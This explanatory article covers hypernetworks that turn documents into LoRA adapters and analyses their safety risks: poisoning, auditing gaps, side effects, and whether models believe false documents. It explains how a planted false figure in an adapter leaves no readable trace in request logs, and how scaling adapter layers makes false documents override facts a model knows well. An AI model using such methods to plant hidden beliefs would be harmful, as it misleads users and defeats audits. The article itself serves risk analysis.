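# Safety risks of adapters that write documents into a language model's weights on demand

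## What does it mean to put a document into a model's weights?

A generated adapter is a small set of changes to a language model's weights that a second neural network computes from a document. With the adapter attached, the model can answer questions about the document without having the text in its input. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) dates the first two systems of this kind to late 2024. Until recently the technique had worked only on models of up to 14 billion weights. The Internalizer produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion.

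A language model can hold information in its weights or in its context window. The reasons for wanting to put a document into the weights, and for worrying about it, both start from this distinction.

### Weights and prompts

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To choose each token, the model passes numbers through a long series of matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Whatever the model can recite about chemistry or French grammar comes from these weights, although nobody entered it as a list of facts. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this store parametric memory.

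The prompt is the text that the model receives with a request. It usually holds much more than the user's question, including the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, attached files and search results. The prompt can be no longer than the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives this limit as one million tokens for the company's recent models, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and the service rejects anything longer. Accuracy and recall also fall as the prompt grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so the next request has to include the document again.

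### One false line in a manual

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its maintenance staff and wants it to answer from a supplier's 40-page manual for an air compressor. Page 31 gives the tank's maximum working pressure as 16 bar, but the correct limit is 10 bar. The supplier may have mistyped the figure, or someone may have altered the file on purpose. The rest of the manual is accurate. The company can give the assistant this manual in four ways, and each puts the false figure in a different place.

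The simplest method is to paste the manual into the prompt. Forty pages come to about 27,000 tokens, which fits easily. The false line is then in plain text, so anyone with access to the conversation or the request log can find it with a text search, and the company can remove it by correcting the file before the next request. But as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model processes the whole text again on every call, and the computation needed for attention (the step that relates each token to the others) grows with the square of the input's length.

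Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts only the relevant part of the manual into the prompt. The system cuts documents into passages and indexes them for search. For each question, a retriever finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million 100-word passages. They stress that this kind of memory is raw text, which people can read and edit.

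"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" also showed that replacing the system's document index changes its answers without any retraining. The experiment used one index built from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018, and asked about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands in between. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% or below.

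In a RAG system, the 16-bar line is stored in one passage of the index. Whoever administers the index can read it, and so can the mechanic if the interface displays its sources. Once an administrator corrects the passage, the assistant can no longer retrieve the false line unless the index contains a second copy of the manual.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The company could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new text. A training program measures how well the model predicts the manual, adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve its predictions, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the assistant can answer compressor questions without the manual in its prompt.

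The false line's effect is now spread over a great many weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer can't find the line by opening the weights file, which contains only numbers. The dependable way to remove it is to restore the copy of the model from before the training and train again on a corrected manual. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new model each time, which for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, meant a 350-gigabyte file per version.

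Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way to store the change. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training adjusts only A and B. The pair is the adapter, and the model underneath, whose own weights stay frozen, is the base model. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a scaling factor, which changes nothing in the principle.)

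Here is a 4-by-4 matrix with an adapter of rank 1:

```
      W              B           A                 BA              W' = W + BA

 2  0  1  0          1                        0  1  0 -1          2  1  1 -1
 0  3  0  1          0      0  1  0 -1        0  0  0  0          0  3  0  1
 1  0  2  0          2                        0  2  0 -2          1  2  2 -2
 0  1  0  2          0                        0  0  0  0          0  1  0  2
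```

The matrix BA has 16 entries, but the four numbers in B and the four in A are enough to specify it. The reduction is small for a matrix this size, but a matrix in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million entries, and a rank-4 adapter for it needs 98,304 numbers. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices at that rank, which reduced the file for each new version of the model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

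In the small example, the original W turns the vector (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 3, 0, 1), while W′ turns it into (1, 3, 2, 1). Both matrices turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 1, 0), because A multiplied by that input is zero. So A determines which inputs the adapter affects and how strongly, and B determines what it adds to the output. An adapter alters the computation for any input whose product with A is not zero, whatever the subject, so this one can also affect questions that aren't about compressors.

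LoRA makes removal easier. As Hu and colleagues note, an operator can subtract BA from W′ to recover W, then attach another adapter. If the company fine-tuned an adapter on the compressor manual, detaching it removes the 16-bar line, but also the correct service intervals and part numbers. The operator has to subtract the whole adapter because no one can pick out the few numbers in it that correspond to page 31.

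### Context distillation

A and B need a training target. Training on the manual's own text, the obvious choice, has a different effect from putting that text in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the list and then given an empty prompt does not predict 64, because fine-tuning has made it more likely to produce similar lists rather than to continue from 63.

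Their remedy was context distillation: training a model without a text in its prompt to answer as it would with the text there. The original model, with the text, acts as teacher. The changed model, without it, is the student. Askell and colleagues used the method on a set of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words long, that showed an assistant being polite and helpful. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the aim for questions about a document as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

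minimise KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

Here c is the document, x a question, y an answer, p the base model and p′ the changed model. The KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the approximation gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the original. Charakorn and colleagues define internalising a document as carrying out this minimisation over many questions about it, so that the changed model behaves as if the document were in its prompt.

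In an example for page 31 with invented numbers, the base model has the manual in its prompt and gives 90% probability to "16 bar" and 10% to "10 bar". The changed model, without the manual, starts at 10% and 90%, so the divergence is about 1.76. Training moves the changed model to 85% and 15%, which lowers the divergence to about 0.01. Training has succeeded by the formula's only measure, but the formula doesn't check either figure against the real compressor. If the base model repeats a false figure, a well-trained changed model will repeat it too.

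### Generating the adapter

Ordinary context distillation is slow because someone has to produce questions about each document and then run a training loop for it. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids this loop. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of documents, to output an adapter close to the one distillation would have produced. Charakorn and colleagues needed about five days on eight high-end processors to train one for a base model with two billion weights. On a test with long documents, it then produced each new adapter in 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Ordinary distillation of the same documents took from 40 seconds to nearly eight minutes, depending on the questions used.

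The adapters lose some of the content. On SQuAD, a standard reading test of short passages, Charakorn and colleagues' adapters reached 82.5% of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt. Zhong and colleagues report that their generator is better than earlier ones but still performs worse than a model given the full text. Devine and colleagues measured how often the 284-billion-weight model correctly predicts the next token of an expected output, given the correct text up to that point. The rate was 84.9% with an adapter and 63.4% for the base model, on documents of up to 4,096 tokens, far shorter than the compressor manual.

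For safety, the speed probably matters more than these scores. Changing a model's weights used to take a dataset, a training run and someone who knew how to manage both. Most of the Doc-to-LoRA team works at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose announcement, *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, describes a future where end users specialise models through simple text inputs. Changing the weights would then take about as much work as uploading a file, and a company could easily automate it without anyone reading the whole document first.

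If the company does this, the false line is stored in A and B. The mechanic who asks about tank pressure sees an answer but no source. The request log contains only the question, whereas under the first two methods it would also have contained the manual or a passage from it. The adapter file is a table of numbers, so the false line can't be read there. The manual may still be on a server, but to connect the answer to it, the company needs a provenance record, which lists the document, hypernetwork version and settings that produced the adapter.

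Removal looks easy by comparison. The company detaches the adapter, corrects the manual and generates a new adapter in under a second. This is a real advantage over fine-tuning, and any fair account of the risks has to count it. But it depends on each document keeping an adapter of its own. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, argue that a growing bank of separate adapters becomes unsustainable when documents arrive in a stream, and they combine as many as ten documents into one adapter of fixed size. A merged adapter has no separate BA for the compressor manual that anyone could subtract. The company would have to build it again from the other nine documents, assuming it had kept them. (That follows from the design; Yang and colleagues tested how well merged adapters answer questions.)

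The company might also use the adapter and the document together. Devine and colleagues expect this to be the more important use in practice, since it should raise accuracy further. The false line is then in both the prompt and the weights. If someone corrects the document but forgets the adapter, they create a knowledge conflict, with the corrected 10 bar in the prompt and the false 16 bar still in the weights.

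The operator also decides how long an adapter lasts. The lay summary on the conference page for *Doc-to-LoRA* describes the adapter as a small temporary add-on, while the paper's appendix refers to persistent, reusable adaptations. Both descriptions are accurate, because an operator can discard the adapter after one conversation or keep it attached for a year.

### Three worries

The first worry is data poisoning, which means planting material in what a model learns from or reads to change its outputs. An attacker could alter page 31 to target any of the four methods. It is still unclear whether a generated adapter makes the attack easier, or its effects longer-lasting, than putting the same line in a prompt or a RAG index.

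An adapter can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways even when no attacker is involved. An adapter made from an accurate manual still alters the model's computation for inputs on other subjects, so it might change the assistant's answers about medicines or its readiness to refuse a dangerous request.

The remaining worry is auditing. Months later, an inspector hears that the assistant recommended 16 bar and wants to know where the figure came from and what else the model has learned since its last review.

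There is little direct evidence on any of this. Studies of generated adapters mainly report accuracy, time and memory use. Much of what researchers know about attacks comes from ordinary fine-tuning, RAG and the notes that AI agents keep between sessions, and it applies to generated adapters only by inference. In the impact statement of their 2026 paper, Charakorn and colleagues write that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This matches a stock sentence that ICML, the conference where the paper appeared, has offered in its template, so it is weak evidence of how much thought they gave to misuse. Still, the paper names no specific risk for a deployer to test.

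## How does a network turn a document into an adapter in under a second?

A hypernetwork can produce an adapter quickly because it does no training when the document arrives. Its developers have already trained it on millions of other texts, so it only has to run a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications. Doc-to-LoRA shows the steps most clearly, and several later systems were built on it or compared with it.

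### From text to matrices

For their main experiments Charakorn and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Each layer processes the input in two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens. A feed-forward step then works on each token separately, expanding its vector from 2,304 numbers to 9,216 and compressing the result back to 2,304. Engineers call the matrix that does the compressing the down-projection, and it is the only matrix in each layer that Doc-to-LoRA changes. (The dimensions come from a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.)

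The first step in making an adapter is to run the document through the frozen base model as if it were a prompt, but with no question attached and no answer generated. The useful output is the activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. At every layer, each token has a vector of 2,304 numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. Ten pages of the compressor manual, about 6,750 tokens, produce 15.6 million numbers per layer.

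The hypernetwork has to reduce these to a fixed quantity, since a text of any length must yield matrices of the same shape. It does this by cross-attention. Training has given the hypernetwork eight query vectors, which stay the same for every document. For each query, the hypernetwork computes a score against every token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average over the tokens. Leaving out a scaling constant:

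w_ij = softmax over i of ( q_j · K(z_i) )

u_j = Σ_i w_ij V(z_i)

Here z_i is the activation vector of token i, q_j is query j, K and V are matrices fixed in training, and u_j is the resulting average. Softmax turns scores into weights. If a text had three tokens and their scores for a query were 2, 0 and 1, the weights would be 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so most of the average would come from the first token.

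Eight queries produce eight vectors per layer, whether the text has three tokens or 8,000. The working system passes these vectors through eight such blocks in sequence. Two output networks for each layer, called heads, then turn each vector into one row of A and one column of B, so eight vectors make a rank-8 adapter. A scaling factor for each layer, also fixed in training, sets the strength of the change.

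### The size of one adapter

The down-projection in Gemma 2 2B is a matrix of 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns. At rank 8 its adapter has this many numbers:

```
B    2,304 × 8         18,432
A    8 × 9,216         73,728
one layer              92,160
26 layers           2,396,160
```

The adapter is less than half a percent of the size of the matrices it modifies, which have about 552 million entries in total. At two bytes per number, it takes up 4.8 megabytes, far more than the roughly 28 kilobytes of an 8,000-token text. The adapter saves memory only compared with the working data that a model must keep for a text in its prompt.

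Gemma 2 2B can process at most 8,192 tokens at once. For longer documents, Charakorn and colleagues cut the text into chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens, generate an adapter for each chunk separately, and join them along the rank. They place the B matrices side by side and stack the A matrices. For two chunks:

BA = [B₁ B₂] [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The joined adapter is therefore the sum of the changes for the separate chunks. A document of 32,000 tokens makes four chunks, so its adapter has rank 32 and contains about 9.6 million numbers, or 19 megabytes.

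The compressor manual would also make four chunks, of ten pages each if the cuts are even, with page 31 at the start of the last. If page 3 warned that some of the pressure figures were provisional, the hypernetwork would process that warning and page 31 apart, with nothing to connect them. The sum has a convenient side too. An operator who kept the four blocks separate could subtract the last one alone and generate it again from corrected pages, which narrows the removal from forty pages to ten. (This follows from the arithmetic; Charakorn and colleagues did not test it.)

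Their test of chunking was simpler. They trained a reduced version of the system on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, each with a four-digit "magic number" hidden in filler, and then tried much longer texts in chunks of 1,024 tokens. Recall stayed close to perfect up to 40 chunks, although training had used at most eight. The base model, given the text in its prompt, failed once the text exceeded its context window. But in both training and testing, the model was only asked for the magic number, always in the same words. The result shows that joined adapters can carry one fact that the hypernetwork was trained to look for, which is easier than carrying a manual when the mechanic's questions aren't known in advance.

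### What happens once, and what happens for each document

Ordinary context distillation minimises the gap between the base model with a document and the changed model without it, one document at a time. Doc-to-LoRA's training minimises the same gap averaged over a whole collection of documents:

minimise over φ the average over c, x and y of

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_H(c)(y | x) )

As before, c is a document, x a question about it and y an answer. φ denotes the hypernetwork's weights, H(c) is the adapter it generates from c, and p_H(c) is the base model with that adapter attached. At each step, the training program generates adapters for a batch of documents, attaches them, and measures how much the resulting predictions differ from the base model's predictions with the document in its prompt. It then adjusts φ to reduce the difference. The base model never changes, and the adapters are not needed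 after that step.

Most of the training texts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rest from four question-answering datasets, for about 3.2 million passages in all. A 12-billion-weight model wrote ten questions for each web passage. Charakorn and colleagues discarded that model's answers and had Gemma 2 2B answer instead, with the passage in its prompt, while they recorded its scores for the 16 likeliest tokens at every position. These scores were the target. (The conference slides by Charakorn and colleagues give 20 million contexts with five question-answer pairs each, so the published descriptions of the training data disagree.)

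Matching the scores worked better than the more common method, training on the answers' text. Halfway through training, score matching reached 81.9% of in-prompt performance on the SQuAD reading test, while training on text reached 76.3%. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that a full set of probabilities carries information that a single correct answer lacks, including the base model's uncertainty. But all the questions were about the given passage, and they suspect that this bias contributes to the interference with unrelated questions, which a later section examines.

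The hypernetwork is trained once for each base model, so one trained for Gemma 2 2B cannot make adapters for another model without new training. Once it is trained, each new document needs one pass of the base model over the text and one pass of the hypernetwork over the activations. The operator can generate the matrices for all 26 layers together, which is faster, or one layer at a time, which takes less memory.

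### How fast and how accurate

2WikiMultihopQA is a test whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Charakorn and colleagues used documents of up to 32,000 tokens, although the longest training text had 2,344. The scores below are relative to those of the base model with the document in its prompt, truncated if too long.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory |
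|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers together | 85.7% | 0.21 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84.4% | 0.55 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |

Distillation on the test question requires knowing the question in advance, so it is useful only for comparison. Anyone distilling a real document would have to generate questions, and Doc-to-LoRA was more accurate than that method and at least 130 times faster.

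Doc-to-LoRA outperforms ordinary distillation even though it only approximates it. Charakorn and colleagues propose that this is because the hypernetwork was trained on tens of millions of questions, while ordinary distillation fits an adapter to the few questions generated for one document. On a sample of 100 SQuAD passages, raising the number of generated questions from 20 to 100 lifted ordinary distillation from 50.6% to 65.0% of in-prompt performance, but took more than ten minutes per passage. Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6% on the same sample. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions would eventually overtake it.

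The 82.5% given earlier for SQuAD comes from a larger sample of up to 500 test items. Results on two other sets of long documents were much weaker. On MultiFieldQA, whose documents come from several fields, the adapters reached about 48% of in-prompt performance, less than the 53% from distillation on 25 generated questions. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, they reached 53 to 54%. A supplier's manual is probably more like these documents than like a Wikipedia paragraph.

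Relative scores also don't show how well the base model did. They are based on ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer, in order, with those of a reference answer and runs from 0 to 1. With the passage in its prompt, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.87 on SQuAD but only 0.34 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The adapters' relative score of 85.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA therefore means 85.7% of 0.34, or 0.29.

The baseline for these percentages is also above zero, because a model can answer some questions without any document. When Zhong and colleagues tested a different base model, Qwen3-4B, without the passage, it achieved about a fifth of its in-prompt score on SQuAD and a third on 2WikiMultihopQA. Gemma's good result on 2WikiMultihopQA may therefore come partly from information already in its base weights.

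Results also depend on the base model, so a good score on one may not carry over to another. Doc-to-LoRA gave broadly similar results on Qwen3-4B. But on long documents, Mistral 7B, another open model, did about as well with no document as with an adapter from any method Charakorn and colleagues tried. They don't explain why.

Less than a second is very fast for changing a model's weights, but it is slow for reading a document. Zhong and colleagues timed both on texts of 2,048 tokens. The base model read a text in 182 milliseconds. Generating an adapter took 282 milliseconds with their retrained copy of Doc-to-LoRA and 427 with CLIK, their own system. An operator can also save the results of reading, a technique called prefix caching. A further question about the same text then adds 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for an adapter. The saved text was much more accurate, with an average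 score of 50.4 over six tests against 30.0 for CLIK, the best of the generators they compared. (The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that the answer includes.)

Adapters do use less memory. The saved text took up 288 mebibytes and the adapter 40.5. When a server handled 32 requests about 32 different documents at once, it produced about 8,300 tokens per second with adapters and 5,200 with saved texts. A company with one compressor manual has little to gain from this, but a service that holds documents for thousands of customers has more. Such a service is also the least likely to have someone read each document before it is turned into an adapter.

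### Other designs

Generative Adapter, one of the two systems from late 2024, also starts from the base model's activations. According to Devine and colleagues, the hypernetwork accumulates these activations into an adapter of fixed size as the text arrives, so a longer document gets no additional capacity. Its developers trained it on the text of reference answers. Charakorn and colleagues compared the two systems on SQuAD with Mistral 7B and found recall of 64% for Generative Adapter and 84% for Doc-to-LoRA, against 92% for the base model with the passage in its prompt. Generative Adapter had the highest F1 score, above even the base model's, because its answers were much shorter. A deployer comparing published scores therefore has to check which measure they use.

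A hypernetwork can also generate an adapter from a description of a task. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, trained one on nine existing adapters, including one for mathematics problems. It then generated adapters that matched the originals on their respective tests, and could also generate adapters for tasks it had not been trained on. Text-to-LoRA changes what a model is good at, but it stored documents poorly when the same group later used it as a baseline for Doc-to-LoRA.

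Research on retrieval led to a similar technique called parametric RAG, which Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) review in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*. A retriever finds the relevant documents as usual, but the system attaches an adapter for each one instead of adding its text to the prompt. The original version trains and stores all of these adapters in advance. A successor called DyPRAG trains a hypernetwork to reproduce them. The operator can then delete the stored copies and generate an adapter whenever the retriever selects a document.

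All of these systems must account for the way a model's layers work together. In Doc-to-LoRA, the matrices for layer 3 depend only on the activations that reach layer 3, so nothing from layer 20 can influence them. Ordinary training, by contrast, computes the change to each early layer from that layer's effect on the later ones. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to restore this flow of information from later layers to earlier ones.

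SHINE adds extra "memory" tokens to the end of the document. A permanent adapter, trained in advance, helps the base model gather the document's content into the vectors of these tokens at every layer. A small Transformer (the type of network that language models use) then processes all of the vectors, alternating between attention across the layers and attention across the memory tokens within a layer. This lets information from deep layers affect the matrices for shallow ones. Finally, the system cuts the resulting numbers into pieces and uses them directly as the entries of A and B.

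For that last step the memory has to contain at least as many numbers as the adapter. Liu and colleagues set the number of memory tokens, M, by the formula

M = ⌈ rD / H ⌉

where r is the rank, D the combined input and output widths of the adapted matrices in one layer, H the width of a vector, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the version that Zhong and colleagues retrained for comparison, each layer's adapter had 589,824 numbers and each vector 2,560, which makes 231 memory tokens.

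CLIK divides the adapter into blocks of numbers and lets them exchange information by attention, both across layers and within each layer, before it writes out the matrices. When Zhong and colleagues removed both kinds of exchange but kept the generator the same size, its average F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4. With the same base model, training texts and adapter size, SHINE averaged 21.2 and Doc-to-LoRA 13.6. Doc-to-LoRA's score probably understates the quality of its adapters. On SQuAD its recall was 79%, close to CLIK's 82%, but it gave long answers where the test expected a few words, which lowers F1.

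### The step to 284 billion weights

Devine and colleagues at the company Interval reported the Internalizer in October 2026. To support a base model as large as DeepSeek v4 Flash, they trained the hypernetwork mostly on five small models and then adapted it to the large one. This was possible because the hypernetwork uses most of the same weights for every base model. The final stage still took about three days on 64 high-end processors.

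DeepSeek v4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer sends each token to a few of many specialised feed-forward networks and to a shared one that processes every token. The Internalizer changes the shared network, which Devine and colleagues chose as the nearest equivalent to the feed-forward step of an ordinary model, but this also means a document's adapter acts on every token the model processes, whatever the subject.

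The Internalizer's training task was to reproduce a document word for word from its adapter, and the published test measures the same thing. The accuracies in the first section, 84.9% with the adapter and 63.4% without, are averages over texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. The figures for longer texts are very different. Devine and colleagues tested one set of 32 documents, extracted from PDFs, at every length:

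| Length in tokens | With adapter | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| 2,048 | 86.9% | 64.6% |
| 4,096 | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| 8,192 | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 16,384 | 25.4% | 67.6% |

With a document of 8,192 tokens, the adapter adds almost nothing, and at 16,384 tokens the model does far better without it. The compressor manual has 27,000 tokens. To use the Internalizer, the company would have to split the manual into about seven documents, each with its own adapter, and then find a way to pick the right adapter for a question.

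Doc-to-LoRA handled documents far longer than its training texts, and the number of chunks may explain the contrast with the Internalizer. The Internalizer cuts text into chunks of 512 tokens and never had more than eight in training, so a text of 16,384 tokens required 32 chunks. Doc-to-LoRA's chunks are about sixteen times as long, so its 32,000-token documents needed only four, and it had trained on one to eight. Each added chunk also enlarges the Internalizer's total change to the weights, because its scaling does not shrink as the number of chunks grows. Devine and colleagues conclude that a longer range will require training on longer texts.

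Even within the range that works, an accuracy of 84.9% means that about one token in seven is wrong, or roughly a hundred on a page of the manual. Devine and colleagues observe that names and numbers tend to be the hardest tokens to store, so they gave wrongly predicted tokens extra weight in training. Since a pressure limit is a number, an adapter could easily preserve the wording of page 31 but lose the figure, whether it is the false 16 bar or the correct 10.

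We don't yet know how well the large model answers questions from these adapters alone. In November, Ryan, Devine and colleagues (2026) tested a related use in *Microfitting*. They started with the Internalizer's adapter and trained it further on forty synthetic questions about each document, with the document also in the prompt. On the last of three sets of ten business documents, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 70.5%. But the adapters also made the model lose some of the answers it had previously got right, 40% of them on questions involving 11 to 15 items from a document and 5% on questions involving one to three.

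Microfitting trains on each document, so its adapters are not generated adapters in the strict sense. Making a batch of ten took about 17 minutes on two workstation processors. Ryan and colleagues also found that ordinary training from scratch reached a similar peak accuracy on DeepSeek v4 Flash, but generally needed five or six passes through the questions instead of one, so the hypernetwork mainly saves time here.

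### Is anyone using it?

There appears to be no public documentation of a commercial product that generates adapters from customers' documents. Sakana AI presents Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA as research. Interval has commercial plans, but Devine and colleagues describe the Internalizer as a basis to build on and leave practical tasks to later work. Ryan and colleagues designed microfitting to run on a customer's own hardware, but they report no deployment with a customer. They had no large log of real users' questions, so they simulated the workload.

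The closest thing to a commercial example is a company called Nace, which generates adapters on demand instead of training and storing them, according to The Executive Brief's *Nace’s 90/10 agent split runs on demand hypernetwork adapters*. The article is a secondary account, and the adapters it describes are for particular tasks, so Nace's system seems closer to Text-to-LoRA than to one that turns manuals into adapters.

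The lack of a product is only weak evidence that nobody uses the technique. Charakorn and colleagues have published their code and trained hypernetworks, so a company with a suitable processor can generate adapters for the base models those hypernetworks support without the five days of training. A company that did this for an internal assistant would have no particular reason to announce it.

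## Will the model believe a false document?

The model will usually believe a false document unless it contradicts something the base model already knows well. In one test of Doc-to-LoRA, a small model with an adapter attached correctly repeated the documents' claims about invented companies and people 97% of the time. When the documents contradicted very well-known facts, such as the chemical formula of water, the model gave the document's version 46% of the time. This resistance hinders honest corrections as well as lies, and researchers have already found an easy way to reduce it.

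Saying that a model "believes" a statement means only that it answers as though the statement were true. Answers can also differ in how well they hold up when someone argues against them. Researchers have studied this for ordinary fine-tuning but apparently not yet for generated adapters.

### A contest between two answers

*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) explains the resistance by comparing two margins, the base model's margin for the old answer and the adapter's margin for the new one. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose a document reports that Birmingham has replaced London as the UK's capital. The base model gives London a logit of 14 and Birmingham 8 (the figures are invented), so its margin for London is 6. With the adapter attached, London falls to 13 and Birmingham rises to 11. The adapter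 has moved the difference by 4 in Birmingham's favour, so the adapter's margin is 4, and London still leads by 2.

The document's answer wins when

Δ_adapter > Δ_prior

where Δ_adapter is the adapter's margin and Δ_prior the base model's. Cheng and colleagues call this the override condition. If only these two answers are in contention, the probability of the document's answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ_prior − Δ_adapter))

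If the adapter's margin for Birmingham is 4 and the model's margin for London is 6, the probability of Birmingham is about 12%. Doubling the adapter's margin to 8 raises that probability to about 88%. The tests in "The Override Gap" mostly took the model's most likely token at each step, which would always produce London in the first case. An assistant that samples from the probabilities would still answer Birmingham about one time in eight.

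The adapter's margin is often too small because the hypernetwork's training documents seldom contradicted the base model, so the hypernetwork did not learn to make a larger change when a document contradicts a fact the base model has learned well. According to this explanation, the adapter's margin is roughly constant, while the base model's margin grows with how often the fact appeared in its training.

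Both halves of the argument need some qualification. The adapter's margin varied a great deal across the 194 questions Cheng and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation 1.6 times the mean. They now say only that the margin doesn't depend on the strength of the old answer, which is enough for the argument. The training texts of their base models are not public, so they could not count how often each fact appeared in training. They measured the base model's confidence in the old answer instead. Frequent repetition is a plausible cause of that confidence, but they did not test this link.

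### What KID-Bench measured

To test the account, Cheng and colleagues built KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions about documents they had written. Fictional entities are the subject of 245 questions, and 50 require the model to combine a new fact with its existing knowledge. The other 194 concern claims that contradict that knowledge at one of three levels. A light conflict might concern the host city of a future Olympics, a medium one the number of human chromosomes, and a deep one the capital of a major country. An answer counts as a success if it contains the document's version, so a high score on the conflict questions means the model often repeated falsehoods.

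These are the success rates for Gemma 2 2B with the published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork. The two boosting methods are explained below.

| Method | Fictional | Combined | Light conflict | Medium conflict | Deep conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 96.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 46.4% |
| Selective Layer Boosting | 95.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization | 97.1% | 64.0% | 78.1% | 83.6% | 71.0% |
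| Document in the prompt, no adapter | 97.6% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 63.8% |

The decline from light to deep conflicts is modest, and with 61 to 69 questions at each level it could partly be chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 46% to 69% for light conflicts and 35% to 58% for deep ones. Success falls much more clearly as the base model's confidence in the old answer rises. When the 194 questions are sorted by that confidence, the plain adapter succeeded on 68% of the lowest quarter and 16% of the highest.

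Mistral 7B also resisted false documents most where it was most confident, but its resistance rose sharply only in the highest of four confidence bands. False documents succeeded 55%, 59% and 58% of the time in the three lower bands and 19% in the highest, which contained only 16 questions. Strong resistance may therefore be limited to a small number of facts.

Cheng and colleagues measured both margins for each of the 194 questions, and the override condition identified the winning answer every time. They consider this their strongest result, but it follows from the definitions. The adapter's margin is the change in the gap between the two logits, so comparing it with the original gap only checks which logit ends up higher. The sorted questions are better evidence because the base model's confidence, measured without any adapter, predicted the outcome after one was attached.

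Measured resistance to false documents also depends on which facts are tested. The plain adapter succeeded on 92.8% of 500 questions from CounterFact, a standard collection of altered facts, but on only 42.5% of 40 similar questions that Cheng and colleagues wrote about famous people, companies and films. They attribute the high CounterFact score to the model having only a weak initial preference for the true answers. If that is right, false documents meet little resistance on many ordinary facts as well as invented ones.

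### Turning up the adapter

If the adapter's margin is too small, multiplying A by a number greater than 1 enlarges the margin roughly in proportion, because BA grows by the same factor. But doing this in every layer makes other answers worse. On a sample of 200 SQuAD questions, tripling the whole adapter lowered the F1 score from 70.0% to 47.5%.

Selective Layer Boosting multiplies A by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where the norm of A times the norm of B is largest. A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The calculation takes milliseconds, and the hypernetwork needs no retraining. On a sample of 30 deep conflicts, the method raised success from 23% to 43%. Boosting a random quarter of the layers gave 31%, and boosting the quarter with the smallest products gave no improvement.

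Conflict-Aware Internalization first asks the base model the question without the adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know", the system uses the adapter unchanged. Otherwise it doubles A in a third of the layers. This method raised success on deep conflicts from 46.4% to 71.0%. But the check flagged almost every question for doubling, and only 18% of the flagged questions needed it, so most of the gain probably comes from the doubling rather than the check.

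Even then, the model gave the document's answer for only 47% of the quarter of questions with the strongest prior answers. An operator could raise the multiplier further, to 2.75, which brought success on deep conflicts to 79.7%, with recall of new facts still at 98.3% on a sample of 60. The adapters for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights were only about a quarter as large by norm. With that model, a multiplier of 3 raised success across all conflicts from 35.6% to 74.7%.

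### Protection that nobody designed

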